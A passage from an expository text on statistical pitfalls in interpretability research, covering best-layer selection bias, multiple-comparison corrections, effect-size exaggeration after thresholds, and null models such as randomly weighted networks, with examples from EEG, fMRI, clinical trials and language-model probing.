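Their published results also let us compare the three datasets. The metric is AUROC for two datasets and accuracy for the third. AUROC is the probability of superiority from the first section, applied to the probe's scores.

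| Dataset | Task | Test recordings | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | Alzheimer's disease or healthy (AUROC) | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | four imagined movements (accuracy) | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | two imagined movements (AUROC) | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The drops were much larger in the small dataset, as the formula predicts. Its 159 recordings came from only four people, so its effective sample size was even smaller than 159. The largest drop was for a model called EEGPT, whose AUROC fell from about 0.83 to 0.64. If the scores are normally distributed, d fell from about 1.4 to 0.5.

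The selection method also changed conclusions about whether an intermediate layer carries more information than the last one, a common question in studies of this kind. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage beat the last stage under test selection but fell more than 0.01 below it under validation selection. For LuMamba on the Alzheimer's data, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. Test selection can't produce such a deficit, because it picks the candidate with the highest test score and the last stage is one of the candidates.

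An intermediate stage kept a real lead in 11 combinations. The largest lead was 0.202, for the researchers' own model on Lee2019. The same network with random weights had a lead of 0.183, so Jeon and colleagues attribute the peak to its architecture rather than its training.

The average drop of 0.034 combines two errors. The best test score overstates the best stage's true value, but the validation scores are also noisy, so using them sometimes leads to choosing a worse stage. On average, the best stage's true value lies between the two results, so the average overstatement is at most 0.034.

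### Many layers against one

Selection is especially misleading when only one side of a comparison benefits from it. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) studied how well 27 representations of speech preserve the arrangement of vowels. Phoneticians can place each vowel on a plane by measuring two resonances of the vocal tract. The researchers correlated the distances between vowels on this plane with the distances between the same vowels in each representation. The median correlation was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models and 0.85 for simple spectral features.

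Each trained model had 13 or 25 layers, while each spectral feature had only one version. Reporting every system at its best layer therefore gave the trained models many more chances to score well. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this advantage accounts for 46% of the reported margin.

The researchers repeated the test on computer-generated images, for which the true arrangement is known exactly. They compared each of three trained vision models with each of four baselines that use no trained network, such as raw pixels, for a total of twelve pairs. When each model used its best layer, a baseline rivaled the trained model in one pair. When all the models used the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way through, this happened in five pairs, and raw pixels beat all three models.

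A fixed depth can also be unfair, because it may fall on a layer that suits one model badly. Khaous and Wisniewski used it to estimate the advantage of selection and did not claim that it removes the problem. They also tried a leave-one-out rule, which chooses a layer without using the condition it will be scored on. This rule lets each model use a layer that suits it without rewarding a lucky choice, and it gave three contested pairs. Averaged over all conditions, raw pixels scored 0.69, ahead of two of the three models at their best layers (0.63 and 0.65), so a careful reader would have noticed a problem even under the best-layer rule.

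### When selection adds little

The error in each layer's estimate has one part shared by all layers and one part specific to that layer. The shared part comes from using the same prompts at every layer. It raises or lowers every estimate by the same amount, so it can't affect which layer scores highest. Only the layer-specific parts cause the winner's curse, and they shrink as the sample grows, so using four times as many prompts halves the bias.

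The bias also nearly disappears when one layer is clearly the best. Suppose we estimate d for two layers, with independent errors and 100 prompts per condition. If both layers have a true d of 2.0, the larger estimate is too high by about 0.10 on average. If the true values are 2.0 and 1.5, noise rarely changes which layer has the larger estimate, and that estimate exceeds 2.0 by less than 0.01 on average.

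Picking the layer with the highest estimate can inflate d even when the true effect is the same at every layer. If all 32 layers had a true d of 2.0 and independent errors, the highest estimate would average 2.36. This bias is less of a concern when the measured values are similar across layers. An estimate at a layer chosen in advance has no selection bias, so if the highest estimate is only 0.05 above it, reporting the best layer has raised d by only 0.05.

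The bias from picking the best layer is proportionally smaller when the real effect is large. With 100 prompts per condition and 32 independent layers, picking the best layer would typically raise a true d of 0.2 at every layer to about 0.5, and a true d of 5 to about 5.6. Searching over layers can't explain a held-out d of 5 in a study of this size, but it could account for much of a d of 0.5.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found almost no selection effect when probing three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fixed the layer at about 0.44 of each model's depth before the experiments, then tested ten depths for three concepts: truthfulness, sentiment and whether the model could answer a question. From three eighths of the depth upward, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers for any model and concept. AUROC at the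 fixed layer was never more than 0.006 below that at the best layer.

In that comparison, they had also chosen each layer's best direction on the same data they used to report results. For truthfulness and sentiment, they repeated the comparison, choosing the direction on one half of the held-out data and measuring AUROC on the other half. The fixed layer's AUROC was still within 0.006 of the best layer's, and the best layer changed in only one of six cases, by a margin of 0.002.

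With 2,938 held-out answers for truthfulness, the standard error of each AUROC was about 0.004. Even if ten layers had equal true AUROCs and independent errors, the highest measured AUROC would exceed the true value by only about 0.006. The largest gap, between AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.967, corresponds to about 0.1 in d.

Steering was much more sensitive to the layer. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much a push along the difference-in-means direction raised the log-probability of a true answer relative to the best false one. In Llama, the effect was 0.455 at layer 10, 0.333 at layer 14 and 0.011 at layer 28. These values are only roughly comparable, because the push was limited by its side effects on unrelated text and the limit varied between layers. A layer that is safe for probing may therefore be a poor choice for steering.

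Selection also failed when the steering effects were small. At layer 36 of Gemma, the direction that steered best toward true answers on half of the held-out questions pushed the model slightly toward false answers on the other half, with an effect of −0.022. On that second half, the ordinary difference in means had an effect of 0.027.

### Using separation to choose a steering layer

A d that is unreliable as an estimate can still be useful for ranking layers. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d this way in *Sweep Less, Steer More* to avoid testing every layer. For each layer, they calculated d′, the in-sample d along the difference-in-means direction between examples that show a behavior, such as sycophancy, and examples that don't.

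A full search covered 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 steering runs for each behavior. The researchers compared it with steering only at the layer with the highest d′, which took five runs, and with trying the top three layers, which took 15. They tested five behaviors in three models and calculated what share of the full search's improvement each shortcut achieved. These are the medians:

| Activations used for the direction | Highest d′ | Best of the top three |
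|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, at the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, averaged over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The method worked best with averaged activations and worst with the last token of the response. In Gemma, for instance, steering toward hallucination at the top-ranked last-token layer left the score at 0.24, while the full search reached 0.74.

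Hundia and colleagues computed d′ from the same examples they used to find the direction, so the values are inflated, but probably too little to change the rankings much. In the multiple-choice experiments, which used 300 training examples, the highest d′ for each behavior ranged from about 1.7 to 10. If the participation ratio were 40, noise would raise a true value of 1.62 only to 1.7.

The method's success doesn't depend on the inflated d′. The researchers ranked layers on training data, used validation data to choose among the top three and set the steering strength, and measured the result on test data. A d′ that was high by chance could lead them to a bad layer, but it couldn't make steering at that layer look successful on the test data.

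The test sets contained only 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 free-text prompts, so the results for individual behaviors are imprecise. The comparison shows that d′ can replace most of a full search, but it didn't test d′ against a sensible default such as a fixed middle layer.

### Brain scans and clinical trials

Neuroscientists argued about the same problem in 2009. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined studies that correlated people's traits with their brain activity. One study of 13 people found a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and distress at social rejection.

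Such values seemed too high, because measurement error limits how strongly two measures can correlate. The limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which are the correlations between repeated measurements of the same thing. Using optimistic reliabilities of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for brain scans, Vul and colleagues calculated that the measured correlation could not exceed about 0.74 even if the underlying quantities were perfectly correlated. Many of the 274 correlations they collected from 55 articles were higher.

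They asked how the correlations had been calculated and received replies about 53 articles. In 45 of these studies, researchers had used brain activity to choose which voxels to report. In 28 of the 45, they had chosen voxels whose activity correlated with the trait. In all 45, they had used the same data to choose the voxels and to measure the correlation, a form of the circular analysis described in the previous section. This can greatly inflate correlations in small samples. With 13 people and no true correlations, the highest correlation among 1,000 independent voxels would be about 0.8.

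The article drew several replies. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step way to find regions with reliable effects, and that the survey had asked only how researchers plotted their data afterward. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the article's argument overstated and said its main points were already familiar to the field. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this to ordinary selection bias, which it called neither new nor specific to brain imaging.

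The two sides were partly answering different questions. A properly corrected search can show that a region's correlation is not zero, while the value it reports for that region is still far too high. Yarkoni, in *fourteen questions about selection bias, circularity, nonindependence, etc*, quotes Nichols as saying that circularity causes few false positives but often biases effect sizes, and adds that the bias is probably very large in most cases. Yarkoni recommends reporting selected effects with wider confidence intervals that match the search threshold. For example, a search at p < 0.001 calls for 99.9% intervals. (The next section explains how a significance threshold itself acts as a filter.)

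In medicine, the selection often happens after publication, when the most impressive trials attract the most attention. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) searched a large database of systematic reviews for trials with statistically significant odds ratios of at least 5. An odds ratio of 5 means the odds of an outcome are five times as high in one group as in the other. It corresponds to a d of about 0.9 under the usual conversion, so an effect can count as "very large" in medicine and still look modest in many activation studies.

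The public broadcaster KQED reported that just under 10% of the studies had found a very large effect and that more than 90% of these effects did not hold up in further research. Ioannidis told KQED that the effects had usually become much smaller but had not necessarily disappeared. Sample size was a major factor, as the title of Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012) indicates. The researchers found only one treatment with a large benefit for mortality and no major concerns about the evidence. It was a method of oxygenating the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure.

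Small trials like these are expensive to repeat, and their patients vary greatly. But researchers running activation studies on an open model can often write another 100 prompts in a day and check whether the same layer is still the best.

### Separating the search from the estimate

Researchers can avoid the winner's curse by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring d on another. Nested selection does this without permanently setting aside data, because it repeats the search for the best layer in each round of the cross-fitting described in the previous section. In the urgency study, the researchers would compare the 32 layers by cross-validation within the four fitting parts, fit a direction at the chosen layer, and only then score the fifth part.

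The same goes for choosing a token position, pooling rule, feature or steering strength. The final d describes the whole procedure, including the search, because different rounds may choose different layers. If the five rounds picked layers 9, 14, 15, 22 and 27, the held-out d could still be large, but it wouldn't support the claim that the model represents urgency at one particular layer.

All the tokens of a prompt must stay in the same set, as when fitting a direction. Yarkoni similarly points out that splitting each person's brain data in half removes measurement error but not sampling error, because both halves come from the same people.

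Fixing the relative depth in advance avoids the search and makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of layers. Sadeghi and Becker fixed it at 0.44, which is layer 14 of 32 in two models and layer 21 of 48 in the third. But the fixed layer may not be the best one. Steering Llama toward true answers had about a quarter less effect at layer 14 than at layer 10.

Researchers can show how much their choice of layer matters by publishing the result for every layer, as Jeon and colleagues recommend. In the urgency study, this would take one plot of 32 held-out values with confidence intervals. If d rises and falls smoothly around the chosen layer, nearby layers support the result. A single high value between two low ones is more likely to be noise, because neighboring layers share most of their information. For a search over 65,536 features, a histogram of all the effect sizes would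 show whether the top feature is clearly separated from the rest or is the end of a long tail.

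## What multiple-comparison control guarantees and what it does not

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports that several voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest.

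The researchers tested each voxel at p < 0.001 and required clusters of at least three voxels, a type of threshold that many researchers then used instead of a formal correction. The search covered 8,064 voxels, so about eight would pass by chance, and 16 did. An excess of this size isn't surprising, because the processing software blurs neighboring voxels together, which makes false positives clump. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at an error rate of 25%. The team was criticizing a common practice. Of 260 comparable studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, 67 reported results without correction.

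*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through the network, averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, and correlated the principal components at each layer with whether the review was positive. Some components passed p < 0.05, which with 300 sentences requires a correlation of only about 0.11, or a d of 0.23. The researchers deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, which they say would remove these results. A probe trained on the same activations also beat chance on held-out sentences. That result is harder to dismiss, and the next section discusses such comparisons with random networks.

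### Three ways to correct

Suppose the researchers in the urgency study search for sparse autoencoder features that respond to urgency. With 16,384 features at each of 32 layers, they run 524,288 tests, each comparing a feature's average activation on 100 urgent and 100 neutral prompts. If urgency affected none of the features, about 26,000 would still pass p < 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 524,288 tests, the p-value threshold is 0.05/524,288, or about one in ten million, which requires an estimate about 5.3 standard errors from zero. The correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive among all the tests, to 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. This guarantee holds however the tests are correlated, but it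 requires accurate p-values. Most features are inactive on most texts, so the normal approximation behind an ordinary t-test can be badly wrong for p-values near one in ten million.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable share, and declares the first k results significant. For example, suppose ten tests with q = 0.05 give 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.030 as the five smallest p-values, and the rest exceed 0.05. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the first four results are significant, even though the second exceeds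 its own limit. Bonferroni would keep only the first.

This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. To cover any kind of correlation, researchers must divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 13.7 for the feature search. The false discovery rate is an average over imagined repetitions of the study. When tests are strongly correlated, the share of false positives can vary widely around that average, so a list from a single study may contain far more than 5% false positives. If there are no real effects, every discovery is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, which is why the salmon's voxels could disappear under both kinds of correction.

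The third method takes the correlations from the data. The researchers compute the test statistic for every feature at every layer and record the largest absolute value. As in the earlier permutation tests, they then shuffle the labels among the prompts 1,000 times, keeping each prompt's feature values together, and record the largest absolute value each time. They declare a feature significant if the absolute value of its original statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. This controls the family-wise error rate if, for features unrelated to urgency, swapping labels would not change the distribution of the data. Researchers with matched pairs should therefore swap labels only within pairs. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) recommends permutation tests because they need few assumptions, although they require more computation.

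Using the maximum takes only modest computation. To get a p-value, researchers add one to the number of shuffled maxima that match or exceed the original value and divide by the number of shuffles plus one, so even 20 shuffles can give p = 0.048. Combining Bonferroni with a separate permutation test for each feature would take more than ten million shuffles. Using the correlations brings only a modest gain. If they reduced the effective number of tests tenfold, the required z would fall only from 5.3 to 4.9.

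### Effects that pass a strict threshold look larger than they are

All three methods limit false claims that an effect exists, but they don't adjust the estimate of its size. With 100 prompts per condition, a small d has a standard error of about 0.14, so an estimate must reach a d of about 0.75 to pass a z threshold of 5.3.

Suppose that 10,000 of the features respond to urgency with a true d of 0.3 and the others don't respond at all. These are the expected results under four rules:

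| Rule | Smallest d that passes | True features found | False positives | Average estimate for the true features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 0.28 | 5,640 | 25,700 | 0.40 |
| p < 0.001, uncorrected | 0.47 | 1,210 | 510 | 0.54 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 0.62 | 120 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.75 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The seven features that pass the Bonferroni threshold almost certainly respond to urgency. But their estimated effects are all at least 2.5 times the true values, because smaller estimates would not have passed. The stricter rules in the table produce fewer false positives but larger overestimates.

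Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a type M error, for magnitude. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. To calculate it, a researcher assumes a plausible true effect based on outside evidence and works out what repeated studies with the same standard error would find. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting the true effect at p < 0.05, the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when that chance falls below about 50%.

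One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research suggested a true difference well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, statistically significant estimates would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% would have the wrong sign, which they call a type S error.

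They set multiple comparisons aside in their examples, but their code accepts any significance threshold. For a true d of 0.3 and the Bonferroni threshold, the exaggeration ratio is 2.6. A stricter threshold does reduce sign errors, but it increases exaggeration. With a true d of 0.1, about 3.5% of the estimates that pass p < 0.05 have the wrong sign, compared with 0.04% of those that pass the Bonferroni threshold, but the exaggeration ratio rises from 3.4 to 7.8.

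As with picking the best layer, the bias matters little for very large effects. A feature with a true d of 2 would pass Bonferroni almost every time, so the threshold would add almost no bias. Estimates just above the threshold, such as a d of 0.8 from this search, are the ones to distrust.

Statisticians disagree about how useful the exaggeration ratio is. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that it has value in teaching but helps little in designing or interpreting studies. It recommends bias-adjusted estimates or the critical effect size instead, the latter being the smallest estimate that could have been significant. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying that the calculations have mainly rhetorical value, and finds this surprising because the 2014 article recommended them more forcefully. That article did say its software was meant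 more as a demonstration than a tool for routine use. For a feature search, the critical effect size, 0.75 here, is easier to report because calculating it doesn't require a guess about the true effect.

### Errors that a correction leaves in place

Bennett and colleagues point out that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix circular analysis. The correction adjusts the significance threshold for the number of tests, so it can't fix p-values that were already wrong.

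Treating tokens as independent observations can produce wrong p-values. If the tokens of a prompt correlate at 0.02, as in the earlier example, it inflates every z by a factor of 2.2, so an apparent z of 5.3 is really 2.4. Even if no feature had a real effect, the Bonferroni-corrected search would then return about 8,800 false positives.

The correction can also fail when d is measured along a direction fitted to the same prompts. In the earlier example, noise alone produced an in-sample d of 0.9. An ordinary test would convert that to a z of 6.3, which is large enough to pass a correction for half a million tests even though the researchers had fitted only one direction.

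The number of tests must also include analyses researchers tried and dropped. Suppose they ran the whole search 12 times, once for each combination of four prompt sets and three pooling rules, corrected each run for its own 524,288 tests, and reported the best one. If the runs were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. Counting all 12 runs would raise the smallest significant d only from 0.75 to 0.82. Omitting runs matters more when the reported number of tests is small. Going from one test to 12 raises the smallest significant d from 0.28 to 0.41.

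A correction also leaves the null hypothesis unchanged, and the null is usually that the true difference is exactly zero. Hardly anyone believes this about two sets of texts that differ in meaning, since nearly every feature will respond at least slightly to some difference in wording. With 100,000 prompts per condition, a d of 0.03 would pass Bonferroni, and researchers might declare most of the features significant without a single false positive. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing against a minimum effect instead. If researchers cared only about a d above 0.2, an estimate in the original search would have to reach about 0.94 to pass.

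### Defending the best layer with a Bonferroni bound

No multiple-comparison correction removes a confound that affects every test, because the differences such a confound causes are not due to chance. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it handles the other problems carefully. It tests whether probes can tell when a user has not yet given a model enough information to answer. In its 423 conversations, the user reveals one detail per turn, and every turn before the model has all the details it needs is labeled underspecified.

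The researchers trained probes at every layer of four models and reported the best layers, which may have scored well by chance. To check this, they calculated a conservative z of about 7.2 for their weakest headline result, an AUROC of 0.686 on the first turns of the conversations. The corresponding p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ is far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.001 (0.05/49) for the largest model, which had 49 layers.

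This settles whether the probe beats chance. The result would remain significant after a correction for 250 billion tests, so it hardly matters whether 49 is the right number of tests. The sample size is also sound, because each conversation has only one first turn. The researchers kept all turns from a conversation on the same side of each train-test split, so the AUROC is a held-out value.

The bound doesn't show how much the choice of layer raised the AUROC. A z of 7.2 implies a standard error of about 0.026. If all 49 layers had the same true AUROC and independent errors, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.06 too high, and its p-value would still be tiny. Kamiński and colleagues report that, for all turns together, the AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the embedding in all four models, so choosing the best layer can't have added more than 0.05 to that result.

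Neither argument is about what the probes detect. Early turns are usually underspecified and late ones usually aren't, so a turn's relative position in the conversation gave an AUROC of 0.934 without any access to the model, about the same as the best probes. When the researchers compared only turns with the same turn number, a classifier that used the words of the user's messages reached 0.79, and the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. Every layer processes the same words, so the probes could be detecting surface text in all 49 tests. The researchers conclude that the activations contain the information, but not that the probes capture more than the surface text does.

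They also claim that probes trained on some kinds of unanswerable question transfer poorly to others. Choosing the best layer for each new dataset can't have produced this negative result, since it can only make transfer look better.

To limit uncounted analyses, Kamiński and colleagues recorded their decision rules in version control before running each analysis. They disclose that the timestamped record is in their own repository, that they started some runs within minutes of recording the rule, and that they amended one rule before its run. The record makes it harder to choose a rule after seeing the result, but it can't show what they had learned from earlier work on the same data.

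### Estimating the effects that pass

Ordinary confidence intervals lose their stated coverage after selection. In the feature search, a feature with a true d of 0.3 and an estimated d of 0.79 has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.08, which excludes the true value. Every feature with a true d of 0.3 that passes Bonferroni has an interval that excludes 0.3, because even the smallest passing estimate has an interval that starts at 0.47.

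In 2005, Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. If researchers select R of m effects, they build each interval at a confidence level of 1 − Rq/m instead of 1 − q. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) gives an example with 932 effects selected from 100,000. The adjusted intervals extend 3.5 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, and 4.6% of them miss, close to the intended 5%. For seven features selected from 524,288, the intervals extend about five standard errors to each side. The interval around 0.79 then runs from 0.06 to 1.52, which includes 0.3 but is too wide to give much information about the size of the effect.

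The guarantee holds only on average over all the selected effects. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) shows that the intervals miss too often for the highest-ranked effects and too rarely for the moderately ranked ones. A paper that highlights its top feature is therefore relying on one of the intervals that tend to miss too often. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) notes that the guarantee becomes very weak when researchers select everything, since ordinary uncorrected intervals then provide it.

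The adjusted intervals are also centered on the inflated estimate. *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals* (Frostig and Benjamini, 2025) offers a better interval for cases where researchers select only effects above a threshold. It stays wide on the side toward the threshold but is close to an ordinary interval on the other side. For the feature with an estimate of 0.79, it would run from roughly 0.06 to 1.08, and its center of 0.57 serves as a shrunken estimate.

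*Post-selection point and interval estimation of signal sizes in Gaussian samples* (2014) instead models the selection directly, treating each selected estimate as a draw from a normal distribution with the part below the threshold cut off. In a simple version of this for the feature search, the most likely true d is 0.70 for an estimate of 0.85, about 0.3 for an estimate of 0.79, and −0.5 for an estimate of 0.77. Because such small differences in the estimate change the result so much, an estimate just above the threshold is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

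Shrinkage uses the results for all the features, including those that didn't pass. If most of the half million estimates look like noise around zero, a large one is probably partly noise too, so the researchers pull it toward zero. How far they pull it depends on what they assume about the true effects. If they knew that every true effect was either 0 or 0.3, in the proportions above, they would correctly shrink 0.79 to 0.30. If they instead assumed a normal distribution of true effects with the same average square, they would shrink it to 0.06. A normal distribution suits a search with many small effects, but it shrinks too much when only a few features respond.

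The researchers can avoid these assumptions by measuring the seven features again on another 100 prompts per condition. The new estimates will average 0.3, and ordinary intervals will be valid for each feature, as long as the researchers report all seven. If they report only the features that are significant again, this second filter will make the reported estimates too large, as before.

### The cost in exploratory work

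The strongest argument against correcting is that it discards real effects. In the example above, Bonferroni correction detects seven of the 10,000 features that respond to urgency. Detecting 80% of them would take about 850 prompts per condition. Bennett and colleagues suspect that many researchers skip the correction because they fear losing statistical power, but still consider uncorrected results unacceptable.

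Their argument is strongest when a paper presents its results as findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, from its framework. The uncorrected search at p < 0.001 is expected to return 1,210 real features and 510 false ones, which someone who wants a list to examine by hand may reasonably accept. A threshold of p < 0.05 would be a poor choice even for exploration, because more than four out of five features on the list would be false. As a compromise, researchers can use Benjamini–Hochberg with q set to 20% or 30% and tell readers roughly what share of the list to distrust.

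Medical journals face the same conflict. *5-year review* (2024) quotes the guidelines of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, under which a clinical trial without a planned correction should report its secondary and exploratory outcomes as estimates with 95% intervals and no p-values. The trial's paper must also warn that the intervals are unadjusted and the conclusions may not be reproducible. This works reasonably well when a trial reports every outcome, because about 95% of the intervals will then contain the true value. It would work badly for a feature search that reports only its top results, because selection inflates those estimates most.

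Bennett and colleagues allow a looser threshold when researchers choose a region using half the data and test it in the other half. In the feature search, researchers could take the roughly 1,700 features that pass p < 0.001 and test them on 100 new prompts per condition with Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. This would confirm about 430 real features. Pooling all 200 prompts per condition in one corrected search would find about 2,600, but the estimates would be about 1.4 times too large on average. Researchers should therefore pool their prompts if they mainly want to find features, and keep some back if they want to report effect sizes.

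## Comparing a large effect with random networks, random directions and surface wording

Suppose the researchers in the urgency study have avoided every problem described so far. They fitted the urgency direction on one set of prompts, chose the layer on a second and measured a d of 2.0 on a third, correcting for all the tests they ran. The effect is real and will reappear in new prompts, but it may still reveal almost nothing about the model because they have compared it only with chance.

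Chance is how well a probe would do if the activations contained no information about the prompts, but they always contain some because the model computes them from the prompt. If "deadline" and "immediately" appear mostly in the urgent prompts, almost any calculation that keeps words distinct will separate urgent prompts from non-urgent ones. Comparing the result with a null model is more informative than comparing it with chance. A null model is a system or procedure that lacks the claimed property but otherwise resembles the original as closely as possible.

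### Networks with random weights

Researchers can test a claim that a model learned something in training by comparing the model with the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three experiments of this kind. In each, the researchers trained linear probes at every layer of a language model, did the same for 100 randomized versions, and scored all the probes by cross-validation. They calculated p-values as in the permutation test of the previous section, with randomized networks in place of shuffles. They counted the randomized networks that scored at least as high as the trained one, added one, and divided by the total number of randomized networks plus one. With 100 randomized networks, p can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099.

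| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a movie review is positive | BERT | Large effects at every layer | No layer distinguishable |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers stand out |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Z of about 100 in the embeddings | Z of about 25 in the final layers |

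At the usual 5% threshold, the sentiment result means that at least five of the 100 random networks matched BERT at each layer. Random networks can do this because they give each word its own arbitrary vector. The probe can learn from the labeled reviews which vectors go with praise, so the knowledge of sentiment comes from the probe's training. BERT's advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, even though probes on 1,000 sentences couldn't establish that it had.

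The researchers similarly warn that the layers that failed the test still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is available from the word alone ("the" is always an article) and survives a pass through random layers. The trained network's contribution is its advantage over the randomized ones.

In the third experiment, the researchers kept the model's embeddings (the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer) and randomized only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45), and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, yet the Z-score in the final layers was about 25. If Z divides the difference by the standard deviation among the random networks, as Z-scores usually do, those networks must have given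 nearly identical results. A small standard deviation can make Z huge, just as near-constant answers can make d huge, so the difference in R² is easier to interpret.

The number of random networks also limits how many layers researchers can test. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require p-values below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Researchers can instead compare each network's best score across all layers, for which 20 random networks are enough.

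Suppose the researchers in the urgency study run their whole analysis on 20 random networks and get values of d from 1.5 to 1.8, with an average of 1.65. The trained model's d of 2.0 is higher than all of them, but most of the effect doesn't depend on training. When a probe combines two independent signals optimally, the squares of their effect sizes add up. If the trained model kept everything the random networks keep and added an independent signal, that signal alone would have a d of √(2.0² − 1.65²), or about 1.1, so the simple difference of 0.35 would understate what training added.

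Sometimes most of an effect remains after comparison with a random network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a network trained on transcripts of chess games. Researchers reconstructed the position of the pieces from the trained network's sparse autoencoder features with a score of 0.85. The score was 0.01 for a randomly initialized network, so the features clearly depended on something the network had learned.

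Researchers can also randomize the measuring tool. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, though they do worse at controlling a model's output on specific tasks. A high score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the network's own features.

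### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other null models and asks researchers to report which one they used, because each answers a different question:

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Did training contribute anything? |
| Random layers, original embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | Do the layers add to the embeddings? |
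| One block of layers reinitialized | The rest of the trained network | Does this block contribute? |
| Partially trained checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Did later training contribute? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Does the result depend on particular axes, such as single neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The activations themselves | Do the activations predict the labels at all? |

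The null model has to suit the method being tested. If researchers rotate the activations and train a new linear probe, the new probe will usually score exactly as well as the original because it can learn correspondingly rotated weights. Rotation is therefore useless for testing such a probe, though it is suitable for testing claims about individual neurons. Shuffling the labels, as in the earlier permutation tests, only shows whether a result beats chance.

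These comparisons can take little compute, because researchers can rotate activations or shuffle labels without retraining the model, and can reuse stored activations. Partially trained checkpoints are available only if the developer published them.

### Random directions

Researchers can also keep the trained model and replace the urgency direction with other directions, to test whether the urgency direction separates the prompts better.

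If researchers choose directions uniformly at random, the comparison is far too easy, because almost any direction related to the prompts would beat a random one. In 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If the true d along the urgency direction is 2.0, a random direction would typically have a true d of about 0.03.

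A stricter test draws random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they tend to lie along the axes where activations vary most. Reblitz-Richardson used this null model to test whether one direction, such as a direction for refusing a request, lies within the space spanned by three directions for moral content. The test measures the length of the direction's projection onto that space, which is 1 for a unit-length direction that lies entirely inside it. A direction counted as related only if its projection was longer than those of 95% of the random directions.

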